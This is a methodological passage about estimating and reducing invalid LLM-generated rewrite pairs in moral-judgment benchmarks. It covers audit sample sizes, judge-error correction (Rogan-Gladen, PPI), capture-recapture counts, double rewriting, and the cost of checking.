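| Conclusion | Risk from off-target changes |
|---|---|
| Surface edits seldom change the verdict | Low, because faults would mostly add flips |
| Changing the viewpoint destabilises verdicts even when the conflict is the same | High, and the prompts changed too |
| Self-justification increases blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points | High, because the effect is so small |
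| Changing the order or position of instructions changes verdicts | None for the unaltered posts, because nobody rewrote them |

The result on self-justification is particularly fragile because some of those rewrites also deleted the narrator's remorse. If 4% of the rewrites did this and half of those led a model to start blaming the narrator, the deletions alone would shift the result by two percentage points.

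The results for instructions have a different weakness. When the researchers removed the fixed verdicts and let the models answer freely, 55% of the verdicts changed, but another model had to sort the free answers into categories. In a check of 59 answers, its labels matched those of the two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous answers in the check, and agreement was much better on whether the response blamed the narrator at all. But some of the 55% must be scoring error, a problem Cho and colleagues also had with free-form answers.

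### When filtering changes little

Karvonen and colleagues provide evidence that faulty pairs don't always matter. They repeated their two main analyses without any of CHIVE's filters, which more than tripled the number of claims about Gemma 3 27B.

They mainly asked whether interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable, help a second model predict which edits will change the first model's behaviour. They scored the predictions by the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the filtered claims, the predictor scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Without the filters, scores fell by a few points and the tools still didn't help.

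The other analysis did change slightly. Karvonen and colleagues had trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on filtered claims, but beat it by 0.015 and 0.033 on unfiltered claims, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The gains were mostly on the claims about vague causes that the concreteness filter removes.

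The main result held partly because CHIVE uses its pairs for a less demanding purpose than a moral test does. Each claim predicts the effect of an edit, which the researchers then measure by running it. If an edit changes two things, its effect can still be measured, and the claim can be labelled correctly as long as the description mentions both changes. In a moral test, the same edit would lead the researcher to credit the target feature with an effect that something else caused. The reanalysis also mainly tested the concreteness filter, which removed far more claims than the filter for multiple changes.

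Bad data tend to hide real differences, so a finding of no difference can easily persist when the claims are left unfiltered. The result on the cleaner, filtered claims is more convincing, and the unfiltered result adds little to it.

The more general reason is that the predictor faced the same claims with and without the tools. If two models take the same moral test, the difference between their observed rates is

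*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (1 − *e*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂) + *e*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

When both models react to the invalid pairs in the same way, the last term disappears. Suppose their true flip rates are 20% and 10%, 8% of the pairs are invalid, and each model flips on half of those. The observed rates are then 22.4% and 13.2%. The second model's rate is about a third too high, but the gap between the models shrinks only from 10 points to 9.2. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that Qwen flips more often than GPT-4.1 when the viewpoint changes is therefore more reliable than either model's rate.

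This protection doesn't extend to comparisons between surface and viewpoint rewrites, which probably contain different shares of invalid pairs. It also fails when one model detects the off-target changes more often than another. Suppose 10% of a set of invariance pairs are invalid because they contain a morally relevant change. Model A changes its verdict on 5% of the valid pairs and 90% of the invalid ones, and model B does so on 8% and 30%. The observed rates are 13.5% for A and 10.2% for B, so A appears less consistent, although it is more consistent on the valid pairs and usually right to change its verdict on the others.

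## Estimating the remaining error and the cost of reducing it

How much invalid pairs distort a test depends on how many remain. An exact count would require someone to read every pair without making a mistake, but a fairly small audit can put limits on the number.

### How many pairs to read

If a share *e* of the pairs is invalid, a random sample of *n* pairs contains no invalid ones with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An audit that finds no errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any *e* for which this probability is below 5%. The upper bound is

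*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 100 pairs, that is about 3%. A set of 10,000 pairs could therefore still contain nearly 300 invalid ones even if an audit of 100 found none.

When the audit finds errors, the usual confidence interval for the error rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval. It contains every rate at which the observed number of errors would not be surprisingly high or low.

| Pairs read | Upper bound if none is invalid | 95% interval if 6% are invalid |
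|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2% to 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4% to 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% to 8% |

The size of the full set hardly affects the width of the confidence interval unless the sample is a large part of the set. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which estimates the share of wrong labels in existing datasets, adjusts its intervals for the size of the set. The standard adjustment multiplies the width by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the set and *n* is the size of the sample. For a sample of 100 from the 32,000 Reddit rewrites, the factor is 0.998.

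In that audit, six of the 100 rewrites were rejected by at least one reviewer, which gives the interval of 2% to 13%. But 26 were flagged by at least one reviewer for an unintended change, and counting those as errors gives 18% to 36%. The two intervals don't overlap, so deciding what counts as an error would be more useful than reading more rewrites. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every invalid pair. If they catch only half and raise no false alarms, finding six in 100 suggests a true rate of 12%.

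### Which pairs to sample

The sample used to estimate the remaining error has to come from the pairs that passed every filter. An audit of the raw output measures the writing model's error rate, which can be much higher than the rate in the finished test. If the researchers change a prompt or a filter after the audit, they need a fresh sample, because they have fitted the new version to the errors in the first one.

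They should also sample each type of rewrite separately. Suppose a set has 8,000 surface edits, 2% of them invalid, and 2,000 viewpoint changes, 20% of them invalid. The overall rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

which describes neither type well. A simple random sample of 100 would include only about 20 viewpoint changes. Reading 150 of each type gives a usable estimate for both, and weighting the two results by the types' shares of the full set recovers the overall rate. Even if all nine or so rewrites of one kind in the Reddit audit were faultless, the error rate for that kind could be as high as 28%.

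Rewrites of the same story tend to share faults, so 100 pairs from 20 stories give a less precise estimate of the remaining error than 100 pairs from 100 stories. The simplest solution is to draw one pair per story.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge model can read the whole set, but the share of pairs it flags is not the share that is invalid. If *q* is the true share of invalid pairs, the judge flags

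*f* = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*)(1 − specificity)

Solving for *q* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*q* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of the pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. Then *q*, the share of pairs that are invalid, is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. Of 10,000 pairs, 909 are invalid. The judge flags 545 of these and misses 364, and it also flags 455 valid pairs. The remaining error among the 9,000 pairs it keeps is therefore 364/9,000, or about 4%.

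*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to text pairs, though not moral ones. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which the researchers used to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

When invalid pairs are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's specificity. In the example, a specificity of 0.92 instead of 0.95 would reduce the estimate from 9.1% to 3.8%, and a specificity of 0.98 would raise it to 13.8%. Testing the judge on 100 valid pairs can't distinguish these cases, because five false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 2% to 11%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same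 difficulty in content moderation and recommends spending most of the checking budget on items without violations. If the judge flags fewer pairs than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative estimate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. In the example, calibrating the judge on 100 valid and 100 invalid pairs gives an interval for *q* from 0% to about 15%. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever label, valid or invalid, would narrow the interval most.

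### When the error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues show that a researcher can calibrate a judge on one set of items and correct its results on another, provided that its error rates depend only on whether an item is good or bad. When judges check rewrites, their error rates seem to depend on other things too. In Kaliutau's test, DeepSeek missed 16% of planted changes when nothing else had changed and 78% when the rest of the passage was also reworded.

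Suppose a researcher calibrates DeepSeek on small edits and then uses it to check a set of retold stories, 10% of which are invalid. If its specificity is 0.95, it flags 6.7% of the stories. With the small-edit sensitivity of 0.84, the formula gives an estimate of 2% invalid, a fifth of the true figure. With the correct sensitivity of 0.22, the estimate would be 10%.

Comparisons can also be wrong when a judge's accuracy differs between the things being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions, then scored each judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's. Calibrating on one model and applying the result to both led to a confident but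 wrong conclusion about which model was better. A researcher who uses one calibration to compare surface edits with viewpoint changes runs the same risk.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an estimate only where the calibration data cover the relevant cases, and otherwise reporting a range. For moral pairs, this means measuring the judge's error separately on each type of rewrite.

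### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the share of invalid pairs without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People check a random sample of the set, the judge checks all of it, and the researcher uses the sample to measure the error in the judge's rate. Suppose people find 9% of the sampled pairs invalid, while the judge flags 12% of the sample and 10% of the other pairs. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 10% gives an estimate of 7% invalid pairs.

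A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge rate in the rest − judge rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, while setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's output. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI gives narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table shows the results of their formulas for a set of 10,000 pairs in which 9.1% are invalid and people have read a random 200. The weaker judge, described above, has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and the stronger one has 0.9 and 0.98.

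| Method | Margin of error, weaker judge | Margin of error, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| PPI | ±4.0 points | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 points | ±2.2 points |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. PPI++ helps, but only as much as reading about 75 more pairs by hand. The stronger judge helps as much as reading about 460 more pairs.

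Gains can be even smaller in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares versions of software agents, using test results as the true labels. With 80 audited pairs of tasks, the interval based on true labels alone was 14.9 points wide. PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2, and ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8. Intervals based on the judges alone contained the reference value only 80% of the time.

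To estimate remaining error with these methods, the researcher needs either a different judge from the one that filtered the set or a score from that same judge instead of a yes or no. The filtering judge accepted every pair left in the set, so its verdicts no longer distinguish one pair from another.

The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge against fallible people measures its agreement with them, and that their mistakes carry into the corrected result. If two reviewers can't agree on which rewrites contain an unintended change, no correction can recover the true number of rewrites that do.

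### Estimating what two checkers missed

Two independent checkers can give an estimate of the errors that neither found. Suppose one finds 12 invalid pairs and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second checker found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that the second finds about half of all invalid pairs. If 10 is half, the total is 20:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different pairs, so they probably missed about 4.

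Ecologists use this method to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate missed defects since a study by Eick and colleagues, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). That paper uses Chapman's version, which behaves better in small samples:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

It gives 19.4 here, or about 3 missed.

Someone has to confirm which flags are real errors before calculating the estimate. False alarms raise each checker's total but rarely overlap, so they inflate the result. In the Reddit audit, one reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8, with only one in common, so the simple formula gives 152 faulty rewrites in a sample of 100.

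Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. If the set also contained ten invalid pairs that neither checker could recognise, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6. The estimate would still be 4 missed pairs, but the true number would be 14.

Judge models share many blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 sentence pairs to label for entailment, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

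effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 2.2. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8.

Suppose two judges each catch 60 of 100 invalid pairs and their misses have that same correlation of 0.39. About 45 of the pairs will be caught by both judges. The overlap formula then gives a total of 79 invalid pairs, with about 5 missed by both judges, but the actual number missed by both is 25.

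Choosing different models helps only to a limited extent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Pairing a judge model with a careful human reader is probably better, but the resulting estimate of remaining error is still best treated as a minimum.

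### Rewriting the rewrite back

Researchers can also leave some errors in place and try to make them cancel. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to estimate how much a feature, such as positive sentiment, affects the scores that reward models give chatbot responses during training. A language model rewrites each text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any unintended changes the language model tends to make affect both sides of the comparison.

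The researchers tested this on film reviews by adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked whether beginning with a vowel affects the score, which it shouldn't. GPT-4o corrected the errors whenever it rewrote a review, without being asked. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. Comparing originals with first rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as the researchers added more errors. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero.

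The proof that the method works rests on two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.
2. Their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the target feature.

Corrected spelling fits both quite well. Moral details often don't.

For the ladder story, the writing model would turn Rewrite B back into a version without asking, in which Dana still borrows from an elderly neighbour who needs the ladder that day. Here are some invented scores for how wrong a model considers each version, from 0 to 10:

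| | Neighbour's need not mentioned | Elderly neighbour needs the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Dana doesn't ask | 4 (base case) | 9 (Rewrite B, rewritten back) |
| Dana asks | 1 (Rewrite A) | 5 (Rewrite B) |

Comparing the base case with Rewrite B suggests that asking makes the act worse by 1 point. Comparing Rewrite B with its own rewrite shows that asking improves the act by 4 points, which has the right sign but is larger than the 3-point improvement in the original story. The second assumption fails because asking matters more when the neighbour needs the ladder.

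Yes-or-no verdicts make this worse. If every score above 3 counts as "wrong", the model's verdict differs between the base case and Rewrite A but not between Rewrite B and its rewrite, so the doubly rewritten pair would not show the model's sensitivity to consent.

Moral details often interact in this way. The value of paying a debt, for example, depends on what the person gives up to do it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, people rated somebody who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves" as clearly ethical, with an average of 2.56. When the purchase became "food for their children", the average fell to −0.32.

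The first assumption can also fail. A writing model may invent a motive to make an accidental injury deliberate, then invent a slippery floor to make it accidental again. Each addition is made in only one direction. In Rao and colleagues' released data, people rejected 15.8% of the contexts meant to make an action more acceptable and 12.4% of those meant to make it less acceptable. This gap could be due to chance, but a researcher planning to use double rewriting should check whether error rates differ between the two directions.

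Even when the errors cancel, the comparison may be about a different story from the original. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". This change is harmless in a film review but could matter in a moral dilemma. Any human ratings of the original dilemma would no longer apply.

Double rewriting is more promising for faults that rewriting back does not undo. For the Reddit rewrite that lost the narrator's remorse, rewriting back could produce the missing comparison text, which would contain neither the remorse nor the claim of innocence. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

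### Other ways to allow for imperfect rewrites

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compare the intended edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, so most of the apparent gender effect was probably a general sensitivity to wording. When they re-examined an earlier study of medical prompts this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method doesn't erase every effect, since it did detect gender bias in a task that matched biographies to occupations.

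For moral pairs, a paraphrase baseline would remove the effect of rewording but not the effect of off-target changes that come with the target feature. For example, a story about failing to act may include an extra colleague, whom an ordinary paraphrase wouldn't usually add.

Writing several versions of each edit also helps. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, asked simulated shoppers about products and found that each wording tended to push many shoppers in the same direction. Standard significance tests treat the shoppers as independent. In some set-ups, these tests found a false difference between two groups of messages about the same product more than 80% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For the same number of queries, running 20 wordings five times each detected real differences better than running five wordings 20 times each.

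*VoirDire* (2026) calculates a limit on how much errors could distort the result, without assuming that they cancel out. The limit grows with the frequency and size of the unintended changes, so calculating it requires estimates of both.

### What it costs to check 10,000 pairs

The following calculation compares four plans for 10,000 generated pairs, of which 909 are invalid. Each pair consists of two 300-word stories.

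- **Judge:** It has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. At the prices that Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), a check with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens costs 1.75 cents.
- **Readers:** As in the earlier examples, three people check each pair for a total of $3, and each catches half of the invalid pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones.
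- **Expert:** An expert spends four minutes on every pair that any reader flags, at $60 an hour, and always decides correctly.

The wages and the human error rates are assumptions, and the totals exclude platform fees.

| Plan | Cost | Pairs kept | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check all 10,000 | $43,000 | 9,205 | 1.2% |
| Judge checks all 10,000, people audit 300 of those it keeps | $1,400 | about 9,000 | about 4% |
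| People check 1,000 unfiltered pairs | $4,300 | 920 | 1.2% |
| Judge checks all 10,000, people check 1,000 of those it keeps | $4,400 | 965 | 0.5% |

The judge costs $175 and removes 545 invalid pairs, or about 32 cents per pair removed. Having people check all 9,000 pairs that it keeps would cost about $37,600 and remove another 318, or nearly $120 per pair removed. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper model could do their investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus. A similar reduction could bring the judge's cost below $20, but the saving would be trivial compared with the cost of human review.

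The last plan looks best for most purposes. It produces a much smaller test than the second plan, but a larger test isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose these are invariance pairs, and a model flips on 10% of valid pairs and half of the invalid ones. With 9,000 pairs and a remaining error of 4%, the observed flip rate would be 11.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10.9% to 12.3%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. With the 965 hand-checked pairs, the observed rate would be 10.2%, with a wider interval of about 8.3% to 12.1%, which includes the true rate.

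A large set is still useful for studying rare kinds of case, or for comparing models that react to the invalid pairs in the same way. The 0.5% is also optimistic, because it holds only if human reviewers catch the judge's misses as often as they catch other errors. If the reviewers together caught only half of those misses, the remaining error would be about 2%.

At the same Opus prices, generating a 400-token rewrite from a 600-token prompt costs 1.3 cents, so researchers can afford to lose good pairs. It usually makes sense to set the judge to reject doubtful pairs and generate more, provided the judge doesn't mostly reject one kind of story.

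### Comparing discard rates

Published discard rates vary widely.

| Study | Check | Discard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Klein | Two judges, edits to restaurant reviews | 59% |
| Rao and colleagues | Critic, contexts written by GPT-3 | 41% |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Duplicate removal and human review, easy scenarios | 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o, posts retold by the other side | 20% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Judge looking for multiple changes | 6–10% |
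| Klein | Two judges, gender edits to biographies | 7% |
| Liga and colleagues | Five annotators, short phrases | 6% |

A high discard rate can mean that the filter was strict, the writing model was poor, or the filter rejected many good pairs. Some of these figures also include duplicates or unusable base cases. The discard rate is *f* in the Rogan-Gladen formula, so it depends on the share of invalid pairs and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

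For example, three filters could each discard 20% of their pairs and leave different error rates. The first receives a set with 20% invalid pairs and removes exactly those, so no errors remain. The second receives the same set but discards pairs at random, so about 20% of the remaining pairs are invalid. The third receives a set with 40% invalid pairs and removes half of them and no valid pairs, so 25% of the remaining pairs are invalid.

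People later audited two of these sets and found faults in a much larger share of Cheng and colleagues' retold posts than of Rao and colleagues' contexts. But the two audits used different standards, and neither shows how many good items the filters rejected.

A sample of the rejected pairs would show this. In the running example, a random 100 of the judge's 1,000 rejections would contain about 45 valid pairs.
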